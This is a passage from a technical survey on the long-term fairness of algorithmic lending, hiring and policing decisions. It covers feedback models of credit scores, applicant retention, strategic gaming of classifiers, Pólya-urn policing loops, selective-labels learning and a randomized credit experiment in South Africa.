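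If a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 30 points on average, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal whenever 225ρ − 150 is above −30, which means ρ is above 0.53. The best share of B to accept then rises from 40% to 60%. It would be badly wrong to assume that a refusal has no effect on people who must then borrow elsewhere at a higher price, as in Wen and colleagues' model.

A bank that trusts its estimate of Δ does not need a fairness criterion to help group B. It can raise B's average score as much as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example, it would lend to B's second fifth, at an average loss of £500 a loan, but no further. Liu and colleagues suggest this alternative and note that its success depends on the accuracy of the outcome model.

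### People who stop applying

A group can also shrink. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, follow the expected number of people N in each group g:

$$N_g(t+1) = \sigma_g(t)\,N_g(t) + m_g$$

Here σ is the retention rate, the probability that someone in the system stays for another round, and m is the number of newcomers per round. If retention is constant, the group settles at m/(1 − σ) people. With 100 newcomers per round, that means 1,000 people if 90% stay and 500 if 80% stay.

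The feedback comes from a classifier that minimises total errors, so it gives more weight to the larger group. Suppose each group gains 100 people per round and loses a share equal to its error rate, which is 10% for A and 20% for B. A then approaches 1,000 people and B approaches 500. A classifier retrained on that population fits A better, and if the error rates become 8% and 25%, the groups approach 1,250 and 400 instead.

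Zhang and colleagues prove that once the ratio between the groups starts to move, it keeps moving in the same direction. Their proof requires that the group with the growing share always gets better retention and the other group worse retention, and that the groups' starting sizes are in the same ratio as their numbers of newcomers. They warn that a group may disappear from the system. With a steady supply of newcomers, though, its share can approach zero only if retention in the other group approaches 100%.

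If errors drive people away, the gap between the groups can widen under many fairness criteria, including a single threshold for everyone, equal selection rates, and equal false positive rates (which the 2019 paper calls equal opportunity). Equal error rates stop this, because both groups then leave at the same rate and their sizes stay in proportion to the number of newcomers in each.

The criterion has to equalise whatever makes people leave. Zhang and colleagues suggest that loan applicants may leave because they are refused. If so, equal selection rates would keep the groups in proportion, provided that both groups react to refusals in the same way. A lender therefore needs to know why its applicants leave before it can choose a criterion. Zhang and colleagues did not measure why people leave. They tested their theory on synthetic data and on a census dataset that records no departures,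 so they added departures with their own formula.

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate each applicant's decision to stop applying. Each applicant has ten neighbours in a fixed social network, eight from their own group and two from the other. Applicants who would repay stop after two refusals in a row, or after any refusal if the bank is refusing a larger share of their neighbours in their own group than of those in the other group. Applicants who would default stop after any refusal.

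The simulation ran for five steps on synthetic data. The causal criterion in the table requires a person's chance of approval at a future step to be the same as if they belonged to the other group. The unfairness measure shows how much the groups' outcomes diverge over time, and a value of zero means perfectly fair.

| Lender's criterion | Still applying at step 5 | Retention gap between groups at step 2 | Long-term unfairness at step 5 |
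|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 0.244 |
| Equal selection rates | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 0.329 |
| Causal criterion | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 0.053 |

Without any fairness criterion, measured unfairness was lower than in a second simulation where nobody could leave. This was because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out of the calculation, not because the lender had treated people better. An auditor who measures only current applicants could be misled in the same way.

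The percentages deserve less weight. If the bank refuses half of each group at random, an applicant with eight neighbours from one group and two from the other still has a 43% chance of seeing their own group refused more often. When no neighbours from the other group are still applying, which becomes more likely as the population shrinks, the formula sets that group's refusal rate to zero. A refused applicant then leaves if even one neighbour from their own group is also refused. The simulation also raises applicants' features by 1.0 per step in one group and 0.2 in the other whatever the bank does, so some of the measured gap is built in. Dankloff and colleagues present the results as preliminary and plan to vary the size and mix of the network.

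Both models assume that people can leave and that those who do will stay away long enough to matter. This assumption suits a bank with competitors, but not the only lender in a town, whose unhappy applicants have to come back, or the police, whom nobody can leave.

### People who change what the classifier measures

Applicants can also act before the decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a classifier f, with output +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. A person with features x then chooses new features x′, at a cost c(x, x′):

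$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \big[ f(x') - c(x,x') \big]$$

Moving from refusal to acceptance is worth 2 in these units, so people change their features only if the lowest cost of passing is less than 2. One example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books.

Suppose a loan from the bank is worth £600 to each applicant, the threshold is a score of 700, and raising a score costs £20 a point. Everyone between 670 and 700 moves up to exactly 700. The bank can respond by raising the threshold to 730, which is worth reaching only for people who started above 700. It now accepts the people it wanted, but those who started between 700 and 730 have to spend up to £600 to get a loan they already deserved.

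Hardt and colleagues define the correct decision by a person's original features, so in their model every change counts as gaming and no change can make anyone more likely to repay. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) uses the same kind of model and gives the examples of taking out extra credit cards and changing jobs for a higher salary. Extra cards may well leave someone's ability to repay unchanged, but a higher salary probably improves it. A bank that treats both as gaming raises its threshold even for people who have become better borrowers.

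The transition function can distinguish gaming from improvement if the state includes both the features x and the qualification y. Gaming changes only x, while improvement changes both. Suppose 100 people who repay with probability 0.7 raise their scores into a band where another 100 people repay with probability 0.8. The bank can't tell whether they gamed or improved until the repayments come in. If they improved to 0.8, the bank breaks even on the whole band. If they gamed the score, the band's repayment rate is 75% and the bank loses £250 per loan on average. When it retrains, it will then refuse the whole band, including the 100 people who did nothing.

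*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) defines improvement as changing a feature that affects the outcome, and gaming as changing one that merely correlates with it. It assumes that effort e reduces a person's payoff by ½e² and that improvement takes more effort than gaming. In a simple version of this model, if one unit of effort raises a feature by k, and the feature has weight w in the score, the best effort is wk and the feature rises by wk². If a feature takes twice as much effort to change, it therefore moves a quarter as far for the same weight. The bank would have to give it four times the weight of an easily gamed feature to move both equally.

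Changing the threshold may not be enough to make people improve instead of manipulating their features. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can manipulate, improve or do nothing. When improvement costs enough, everyone who acts manipulates. The classifier determines the scores at which people start to act, but the pattern of choices depends only on the cost and effectiveness of the two actions. In that model, a bank that wants better borrowers would have to make improvement cheaper, for instance by paying for training, or make manipulation harder.

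The standard formula also assumes that people know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites earlier evidence that people put effort into changes in the wrong direction, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) adds people whose biases make them respond differently from a rational person. If applicants misjudge which features matter, a bank that raises its threshold to offset perfect gaming may refuse good applicants who never gamed the classifier.

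The cost function can be wrong too. Hardt and colleagues get their efficient learning algorithms for costs of the form

$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$$

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that, for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must then be free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books, which cost money to buy and nothing to throw away. It is less reasonable for two applicants when one has a long record with the same employer and the other owns a house, since neither can become like the other for free.

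When decisions are repeated, the first can change the cost of responding to the second. Someone who got a loan last year may find it easier to afford a course or a financial adviser this year. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models two rounds of decisions by a firm that knows its first decisions will affect later costs but is uncertain by how much. In an MDP, the state then has to include the cost of changing one's features.

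### A population described by two numbers

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, describe a whole group by the distribution of its members' repayment probabilities. They use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its usual parameters are a = cμ and b = c(1 − μ), where μ is the mean and c controls the spread: a large c gathers people around the mean, and a small one pushes them towards 0 and 1. Only the mean changes between rounds. If the bank accepts a share p of the group, whose average repayment probability is μ₊, the next mean is

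$$\mu_{t+1} = \eta\, p\, \mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p)$$

In their worked example, η is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. Someone who repays with probability x therefore contributes 0.99x to the next mean if the bank lends to them, and 0.2 if it refuses. Lending is better for the group whenever x is above 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the cut-off was two thirds. Most of the difference arises because a refusal does no harm in Liu and colleagues' model but moves people towards 0.2 in this one. A criterion that makes the bank lend more widely will therefore look safer in this model than in Liu and colleagues'.

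Williams and Kolter say that repaid loans can produce upward mobility, but their formula doesn't represent this. Accepted people contribute slightly less to the next mean than to the current one, so the mean can rise only if the people the bank refuses average below 0.2 and the formula raises them to that level. If the bank lends to everyone, the mean shrinks by 1% a round toward zero, even if nearly everyone was repaying at the start, whereas if it lends to no one, the mean goes to 0.2. It seems implausible that universal lending to reliable borrowers would end up worse than no lending in any credit market.

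In the worked example, a bank earns 25% on a repaid loan, has a discount factor of 0.6 and can treat each group separately. Williams and Kolter report that groups whose mean starts at 0.76 or above end at 0.976, while groups that start lower end at 0.617. They suggest this happens because the bank accepts early losses to improve a group when it expects to earn them back soon enough, and otherwise lets the group settle at a lower level.

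The reported figures don't fit the formula, however. Multiplying everyone's contribution by 0.99 lowers a mean of 0.976 to 0.966. At most 3% of a group with that original mean can have a repayment probability below 0.2, and lifting all of them from zero to 0.2 would add only 0.006. The next mean is at most about 0.972, so the group cannot stay at 0.976. These numbers don't support the idea that a bank may invest in one group and give up on another, though the idea is still reasonable.

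Their main theoretical result is that fairness constraints bring the two groups to the same mean unless the bank's interest rate is extremely high. The constraints they consider, which include equal selection rates, equal opportunity and a single threshold, never set a higher threshold for the group with the lower mean. In their simulation with credit-score data, a single threshold brought the groups together but left both worse off than any other policy did. They also find that, except in trivial cases, the groups don't converge if the bank's estimates are less accurate for one group than the other.

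Two numbers are also sometimes too few to describe the effect of the bank's decisions. Suppose the bank lends to everyone above 0.8, and a year later the borrowers cluster around 0.9 and the people it refused around 0.3. No Beta distribution has two separate peaks inside the range, so the model replaces them with a single curve that has the same mean. Williams and Kolter accept this to keep the mathematics manageable and do not claim that the model fits any particular dataset. The model is useful for comparing lending policies across groups over many rounds, but it cannot track what happens to the people the bank refused.

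### Choosing a formula for the setting

In lending, a repayment or default directly changes the borrower's record, so the score model is a natural place to start. The effects of hiring are less direct. Schwöbel and Remmers discuss quotas for women on European company boards, where a new appointment may encourage other women to compete for such posts. But if a company appoints underqualified women, it may strengthen a stereotype among the people who make later appointments. The two effects have opposite signs, and the second changes employers' beliefs rather than the applicants, so the model needs to include both who applies and how employers judge them.

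School and university applicants have months to prepare, so a model of admissions should start with strategic changes and distinguish learning from gaming. Liu and colleagues also doubt that one score captures enough about a student, and they suggest using several features.

In policing, the transition function should keep offences and recorded incidents as separate variables, or the model will count a rise in recorded incidents caused by extra patrols as a rise in crime. The table also uses the models of hidden qualification described earlier.

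| Setting | Model to start with | What to add | Case in which it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Scores that rise after repayment and fall after default; a Beta distribution for long comparisons between groups | An effect of refusal, and people who stop applying | Refused applicants borrow elsewhere at a higher price |
| Hiring | Participation, with the number of applicants from each group | Skills gained at work, and employers' changing beliefs | New appointments reinforce a stereotype instead of encouraging applicants |
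| Admissions | Strategic changes to features, with gaming and improvement kept apart | Hidden qualification that can grow after admission | Applicants don't know which features count |
| Policing | Recorded incidents that depend on both offences and patrols | Residents' responses, such as reporting fewer crimes | The model treats people as free to leave the system |

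## Specifying what the decision-maker sees

In a POMDP, the transition function describes what a decision does to people, and the observation function describes how much of the result the bank sees. Valdrighi and colleagues note that earlier algorithms for long-term fairness assumed outcomes were available for everyone during training.

Assuming that the decision-maker sees everyone's outcomes can change a model's long-run result. Suppose 84% of applicants in one score band would repay, so a loan to one of them earns the bank £200 on average. By chance, only 78 of its first 100 borrowers in the band repay. The bank needs 80% to break even, so it stops lending to the band. A simulated bank that sees everyone's outcomes would correct its estimate the following year. A real bank gets no new repayment data from the band, so its estimate stays at 78% and it keeps refusing profitable customers.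 A model without an observation function would wrongly predict that the bank corrects its mistake.

Information can be missing in other ways too. A lender sees a score that depends on whether an applicant is qualified, but never the qualification itself. A police force records an offence only if an officer was there or a resident reported it. The lender can count the missing outcomes because it knows whom it refused, but the police don't know how many offences they missed. Their files look the same for an area without patrols as for an area without crime.

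### Inferring a hidden qualification from a score

Let G₁(x) and G₀(x) be the fixed score distributions of a group's qualified and unqualified members in Zhang and colleagues' model, and α the group's qualification rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone with score x is qualified:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{\alpha\, G_1(x)}{\alpha\, G_1(x) + (1-\alpha)\, G_0(x)}$$

Suppose a score of 700 is four times as common among qualified people as among unqualified people. When half the group is qualified, an applicant with that score repays with probability 0.8 and the bank breaks even. If the qualification rate falls to 40%, the probability falls to 0.73, and the same loan loses about £360 on average. The observation function stays the same, because qualified people still get the same scores, even though the probability of repayment at a score of 700 has changed.

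The bank could track this change without lending to anyone, because it sees every applicant's score. If 90% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people score above 600, and 60% of this year's applicants do, then half of this year's applicants are qualified. But the bank first needs to know the two score distributions, which it can learn only from people whose outcomes it has seen. Zhang and colleagues assume that the lender always knows γ(x) exactly, so their long-run results ignore estimation error. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) keeps the hidden qualification but replaces their myopic lender with one that maximises long-term reward.

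### Patrols that produce their own records

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police officer who patrols one of two areas each day. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. The officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. Gohar and colleagues list this kind of model, a Pólya urn, among the common frameworks for studying long-term fairness.

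Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either area, but the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B. A then gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records, so the expected split stays at 60:40. In any one run, A's share fluctuates at first and then settles, typically within about five points of 60%. If the urn starts with only six records from A and four from B, the typical deviation is 15 points. Further patrolling does not reveal in either case that the areas have the same crime rate.

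Now suppose the chance of discovering a crime is 12% in A and 10% in B. The expected numbers of new records per day are

$$0.6 \times 0.12 = 0.072 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.040$$

which is a split of about 64:36, although the true crime rates are in the ratio 55:45. The new records attract more patrols to A, and those patrols produce more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols going to the area with more crime approaches 100%, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

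This can take a long time. If every record counts forever, A's share in the example passes 90% only after the police have collected about three million records. If they set each half-year's patrols using only the previous half-year's records, the ratio of A's records to B's grows by a factor of 1.2 every half-year, and A's share passes 90% after five years. PredPol, a commercial policing system that Ensign and colleagues simulated, used the previous 180 days of records. The modeller therefore needs to know both how patrols produce the data and how long the system keeps it.

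Dividing each area's records by its share of patrols removes the bias:

$$\frac{0.072}{0.6} = 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.040}{0.4} = 0.10$$

Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding records at random. They keep a record from A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and a record from B with a probability equal to A's share. A police force could do this without changing its prediction software, because the correction applies only to the input data. The force does need to keep patrolling both areas. If B gets 1% of patrols, each record from B counts for 100, so one extra discovery changes the estimate a lot, and if B gets no patrols, there are no records from B to weight.

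Reports from residents also reduce the problem, since they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the long-run share of patrols in A at about 57%. This is much closer to the correct 55% than to 100%, but still too high.

They also ran the urn with drug-crime data from Oakland. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and the next had 379. Estimates of drug use based on health surveys implied that the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the uncorrected urn moved towards sending every patrol there, while the corrected urn settled near 56.7%. The correction also brought PredPol's allocations close to the right share on average, though they remained noisy.

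All of this assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If officers stop and search people twice as often in A, they will find more offences per patrol there, and dividing by the patrol share won't correct for it. Ensign and colleagues tested their solution only in simulations, and they acknowledge that it might fail if this assumption doesn't hold.

### Measuring fairness without the refused people's outcomes

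The gap between groups among accepted people is a poor substitute for the gap among all applicants. This is true for equal opportunity, where the gap among accepted people is always zero, and also for qualification rates. In the first example of a bank with two groups, 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B would repay. The bank accepted 700 people from A, of whom 640 repaid, and 450 from B, of whom 400 repaid. The gap in qualification rates was therefore 30 percentage points among applicants but only 2.5 among borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a policy trained to reduce the gap among borrowers can do so by selecting similar borrowers from each group, without making the groups more equal.

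They instead train a second model to predict whether refused people would have repaid, and use its predictions in place of the missing outcomes. The lender can then calculate a gap for everyone, but errors in the predictions distort it. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε the predicted repayment rate among those refused people minus the true rate. For the gap in qualification rates between groups 1 and 0,

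$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + (r_1 \varepsilon_1 - r_0 \varepsilon_0)$$

Suppose the lender refuses 30% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. The predictions are right on average for group 1 but 20 points too high for group 0. A true gap of 0.20 then looks like

$$0.20 + (0.3 \times 0 - 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.08$$

If the prediction error stayed the same and the lender refused even more of group 0, the observed gap would shrink further.

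The direction of the distortion depends on the fairness measure. If the lender compares the share of correct decisions in each group, the bracket has a minus sign. The same errors then make a true gap of 0.20 look like 0.32, because more of the refusals in group 0 appear to be mistakes. For equal opportunity, the errors change the apparent number of qualified people. If 100 people in a group would repay and the lender accepts 60 of them, the true positive rate is 60%. If the predictions raise the apparent number to 120, the rate appears to be 50%.

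For qualification rates and accuracy, the true gap is at most a tolerance ω if the observed gap and the distortion are each at most ω/2. With ω at 0.05 and the refusal rates above, if predictions are exact for group 1, they can be off by at most about four points for group 0 without exceeding the distortion limit. For equal opportunity, both limits are multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the largest share of any group's apparent number of qualified people that is due to prediction errors. In the example with 120 apparently qualified people, 20 are due to errors, so v is one sixth.

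The lender can't check these conditions directly, because calculating ε requires the refused people's outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate ε from everyone accepted by any earlier version of the policy, giving more weight to people who resemble those the current policy refuses. Everyone the current policy might refuse must therefore have had some chance of acceptance before. The estimate becomes less certain as the refused and accepted populations diverge.

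Their proof has a gap here. They derive an upper limit on ε but then treat it as a limit on the size of the error in either direction. If the predictor underestimates repayment by 30 percentage points, ε is −0.3, which satisfies any positive upper limit. The proof also needs a lower limit, which the same kind of argument should provide.

The learning algorithm, called SELLF, repeats the following steps:

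1. The current policy accepts and refuses people for a number of rounds, and the predictor fills in the missing outcomes.
2. The predictor trains on everyone accepted so far, with weights that correct for which people earlier policies tended to accept.
3. Proximal policy optimisation updates the policy. One penalty applies when the observed gap exceeds ω/2, and another grows as the refused people become less like those whom earlier policies accepted.

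The second penalty pushes the policy to accept some people whose outcomes are uncertain. The algorithm doesn't check whether the conditions for a small true gap hold, so its fairness has to be tested.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations with starting populations based on US credit scores, records of defendants in Florida and results from a Brazilian school exam. In the lending simulation, scores run from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. Each lender starts with 1,000 units of money, gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 from a default, the same ratio as in the running example. The table compares SELLF with an algorithm that only maximises reward and with POCAR, an earlier algorithm for long-term fairness. The target was a gap of at most 0.05.

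| Algorithm | Lending: gap in true positive rates | Lending: final money | Bail: gap in accuracy | School: gap in qualification rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR, accepted people's outcomes | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| POCAR, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF, refusing anyone with an acceptance probability below 25% | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

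In lending, POCAR behaved almost exactly like the algorithm without a fairness penalty when it had outcomes only for accepted people, because the gap it measured was always zero. SELLF closed most of the true gap but earned 246 units of profit instead of 625. It also did better than POCAR did when POCAR had everyone's outcomes, which Valdrighi and colleagues attribute to SELLF accepting more people. But this comparison is weak evidence because they trained each algorithm only once. Their ten repetitions reran the same trained policy, and a second training run might have changed the ranking.

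SELLF did not always help. When the lending target was equal accuracy, its final gap was 0.07, against 0.04 for the algorithm that only maximised reward. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that SELLF accepted too many people who then defaulted. When the target was equal qualification rates, the gap stayed at 0.42 for every algorithm, including POCAR when it was given everyone's outcomes, because lending to people with very low scores tends to lower their scores further. In the bail simulation with equal opportunity as the target, two algorithms, including the stricter version of SELLF, reached a gap of zero by refusing bail to everyone.

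### Accepting people in order to learn about them

SELLF needs outcomes from people whom a profit-maximising lender would refuse. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulation with credit-score data to examine what happens without those outcomes. A new lender that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid starts by lending only above a fixed score, then fits a logistic regression to the repayments and uses it as its new rule. The new rule can be close to the best possible when the starting threshold is below 650, but at 650 or higher it is almost useless, even with a sample of 10,000 scores.

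They also prove that retraining can't reach the best policy if the first policy was too strict and no update ever accepts a kind of person whom the previous policy refused. A logistic regression doesn't always meet the second condition, because it can extrapolate to lower scores and recommend lending there. But the lender has no repayment data to check the extrapolation before acting on it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a range of models accept only people with the feature value x = 1, all of whom succeed, so data on the accepted people can't show which of these models is best.

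Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is to give everyone some chance of acceptance. Suppose the bank lends to a random 10% of the score band in which it had stopped lending. If 1,000 people apply and 84 of the 100 borrowers repay, each repayment counts for ten, and the bank estimates that 840 of the applicants would repay. With 100 loans, the standard error is almost four percentage points, so the bank would need more than 300 loans to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 80%. Each of these loans would lose £500 on average if the true rate were 70%, but if it is 84%, continuing to refuse the whole band costs the bank £200,000 a year.

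Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, calculated how long a lender should keep lending when it can't tell applicants apart. The state is what the lender knows: how many loans it has made and how many borrowers repaid. Only a loan changes these numbers. If later profit counts for less, the best policy is to lend to everyone until the repayment record is bad enough, then stop for good, without randomising. The repayment rate at which lending stops is lower at first, when there is most to learn, and rises towards the usual break-even point as the number of loans grows.

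Even this policy can stop too soon after an unlucky run of defaults. Wei found that a lender maximising its undiscounted average profit over an infinite horizon should always keep some chance of accepting applicants, because the cost of learning disappears in an infinite average. Wei assumes that the repayment rate never changes. If it changes, as in the other models here, a lender that has stopped lending won't find out when applicants improve, so the case for continuing to test is stronger.

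Kilbertus and colleagues propose a compromise, the semi-logistic policy. It accepts everyone whom the current model scores above the cut-off, and accepts the rest with a probability that falls from about one half just below the cut-off to almost zero far below it. They tested such policies on the Florida defendants' data. Fixed thresholds did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the policies with random acceptance had the higher total reward. These policies also had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. The researchers treated the dataset as a complete record, although it probably suffers from selective labels too.

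Learning this way raises a serious ethical objection. Kilbertus and colleagues themselves say that releasing defendants by coin flip would be unacceptable. A defendant released as an experiment might injure someone who never agreed to take part. An experimental loan can leave the borrower worse off, and the bank is experimenting because it doesn't know how likely that is. The semi-logistic policy at least never randomly refuses someone the model would accept, but two people with identical records can still get different decisions.

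A fixed threshold also harms people, because a bank can refuse good borrowers for years without anyone finding out. A bank can reduce the risks of experimenting by lending to applicants just below its threshold and not reporting their defaults to credit agencies, although not reporting defaults may change how many of them repay. Randomly releasing defendants whom a court considers dangerous is harder to justify, because the possible harm falls on other people and may be irreversible. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and more difficult.

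Some organisations can learn from existing differences between their staff. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random. A lenient officer accepts 70 of 100 applicants, and 60 repay. If all 100 had received loans, between 60 and 90 would therefore have repaid. A stricter officer accepts 40, of whom 38 repay, which gives a range of 38 to 98. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the most lenient decision-maker provides the best lower limit. The bank does not have to make extra loans as an experiment, but its data still contain no repayment outcomes for people whom every officer would refuse.

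Past decisions may also have depended on something the files don't record. If a loan officer met the applicants and judged them partly by their answers, those who got loans may have been better risks than those with the same score who were refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that, in such cases, the data may determine only a range of possible results for a new policy. To get a single estimate, the analyst has to assume that people with the same recorded features were equally likely to be accepted whatever their outcome would have been, and that all had some chance of acceptance. A bank that chooses people at random, with known probabilities, meets both conditions by design.

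## Estimating people's responses from data

A bank that lends to a random sample of applicants learns how many of them repay. To fill in the transition function it also has to follow the people it refuses, because the effect of a loan is the difference between someone's later state with the loan and without it. For people who start in state s, the average effect on a later outcome Y, such as next year's score or having a job, is

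$$\Delta(s) = E[\,Y(\text{accept}) - Y(\text{refuse}) \mid s\,]$$

Y(accept) and Y(refuse) are the outcomes a person would have if accepted and if refused. Nobody gets both decisions at once, so the bank has to compare different people.

### Why one policy's records are not enough

Suppose half the applicants in a score band have steady work and a 90% chance of being employed next year, and the other half have irregular work and a 60% chance. A loan doesn't change these chances. A loan officer who talks to the applicants lends to 80% of the first half and 20% of the second. A year later, 84% of the borrowers have jobs but only 66% of the refused applicants do. A modeller who has only the score, the decision and later employment would conclude that a loan raises the chance of having a job by 18 percentage points.

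A strict threshold removes the officer's judgement, but the bank then never observes both decisions at the same score. If it lends to everyone with a score of at least 700 and to nobody else, its records contain no refused applicant at 720 and no borrower at 650. Estimating the transition function requires both. Buying everyone's later credit scores would not help, because the bank would still see only what happened to applicants at 650 after a refusal, not what would have happened after a loan.

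People may also respond to the policy as a whole, for example by applying less often. Palit and colleagues point out that the standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule. They contain no repeated applications and no change of policy, so a modeller can't use them to estimate how people would respond to a different rule.

### Real starting points and assumed changes

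Most published models take the starting distribution from a real dataset and assume the transitions.

| Dataset | What it supplies | What the modeller has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| US credit scores from 2003, often called FICO data | Score distributions by group, and repayment rates at each score | How a repayment, default or refusal changes a score |
| Adult, from the 1994 US census | Work, education and income of nearly 49,000 people at one time | Loans, repayments and changes in wealth |
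| COMPAS records from Florida | Defendants' criminal histories, risk scores and later arrests | How release or detention changes a person's later life |
| US mortgage records | Applications, decisions, and payments on some of the approved loans | What happened to refused applicants |

Real data in the first column can make a model look better supported than it is. Palit and colleagues' simulator draws its applicants from the Adult dataset, which has no data on loans. Wealth in the simulator changes only after a repayment, so a loan can never hurt a borrower. This assumption favours policies that lend widely.

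Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, use mortgage records in a similar way. In their model, a borrower's repayment probability rises by k after a payment on time and falls by ck after a late one, while a refused applicant's probability doesn't change. They show that, under some conditions, any single threshold either preserves the gap between two groups or harms the better-off group without helping the other.

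This conclusion depends on what the model assumes about refusals. If refused applicants slowly became more likely to repay, perhaps by saving, the group with more refusals could catch up. The mortgage records don't show whether this happens. Lenders report refused applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but nobody follows those applicants afterwards, and the records of the mortgage company Fannie Mae cover only loans it bought.

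### Approving refused applicants at random

In *Expanding Credit Access* (2008; journal version 2010), Karlan and Zinman measured how loans affect people whom a lender would normally refuse. They worked with a South African company that charged first-time borrowers about 200% a year on four-month loans. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants, rejected 705 as clearly too risky and narrowly refused 787.

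A computer then selected 325 of the 787 at random for the officers to approve. Applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of selection, and the others had a 25% chance. Branch managers made the final decision, and their pay depended partly on repayments. They lent to 172 of the 325, or 53%, and to seven of the other 462.

A survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment reached 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Applicants whom the computer had selected were 10.8 percentage points more likely to have a job (standard error 3.2), and their households were less likely to have gone hungry. The applicants' mental health was somewhat worse, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

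Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so the employment result describes only one transition, from having a job to still having one six to twelve months later. It does not show whether a loan helps an unemployed person find work.

The 10.8 points compare everyone the computer selected with everyone it did not. A comparison of actual borrowers with non-borrowers would bring the managers' choices back in. To get the effect of a loan, we divide by the difference between the two groups' lending rates:

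$$\frac{10.8}{0.53 - 0.02} \approx 21 \text{ percentage points}$$

This estimate assumes that the computer's message affected people only by getting them a loan. Karlan and Zinman report a difference in lending rates of 0.45, although their counts give 0.51. With 0.45, the effect would be 24 points.

Based on the overall employment rate of 80%, we estimate that about 76% of the applicants whom the computer did not select had jobs at the time of the survey. If we use 76% as the probability of keeping a job after a refusal, the 95% confidence interval gives the following probabilities of keeping a job after a loan.

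| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of being selected by the computer | 4.5 points | 10.8 points | 17.1 points |
| Effect of a loan | 9 points | 21 points | 33 points |
| Probability of still having a job after a loan | 85% | 97% | 100% (capped) |
| Probability of having a job after each of five rounds, with a loan in every round | 44% | 86% | 100% |

The upper limit is capped at 100% because 76% plus 33 points would exceed it. The calculation treats the 76% as exact and applies it to the people the managers picked, who were probably better risks. If 85% of them would have kept their jobs anyway, a loan could have added at most 15 points. The last row also assumes that a fifth loan helps as much as the first. Although the experiment clearly found a benefit, a five-round forecast based on it could put the chance of steady employment anywhere from below 50%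 to 100%.

The same experiment provides a rough check on Liu and colleagues' assumption that repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. By the end of the study, 71.5% of the narrowly refused applicants who got loans had repaid in full, so the assumed changes would raise their average score by 225 × 0.715 − 150, or about 11 points. Dividing Karlan and Zinman's estimate by 0.51 gives an effect of about 3 points after 13 to 15 months, with an interval from −15 to +20. This result is compatible with both the assumed changes and no change.

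The check is also limited to applicants who had a credit score, and being selected by the computer made people about seven percentage points more likely to have one. And it can't test the 75 and the 150 separately, because the experiment randomized who was offered a loan but not who repaid it. A model can use the experiment directly if it needs only the average effect of lending, but it needs another assumption if it has separate effects for repayment and default.

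The results apply to narrowly refused applicants whom a branch manager was willing to accept on a second look. They don't cover the 1,405 applicants whom the lender approved anyway or the 705 it considered hopeless. They also may not hold in other markets, so a modeller who applied the South African employment effect elsewhere would be guessing. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) randomly assigned credit to small-business owners in Manila and did not find support for the usual claim that credit increases profits, business size and household consumption.

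### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

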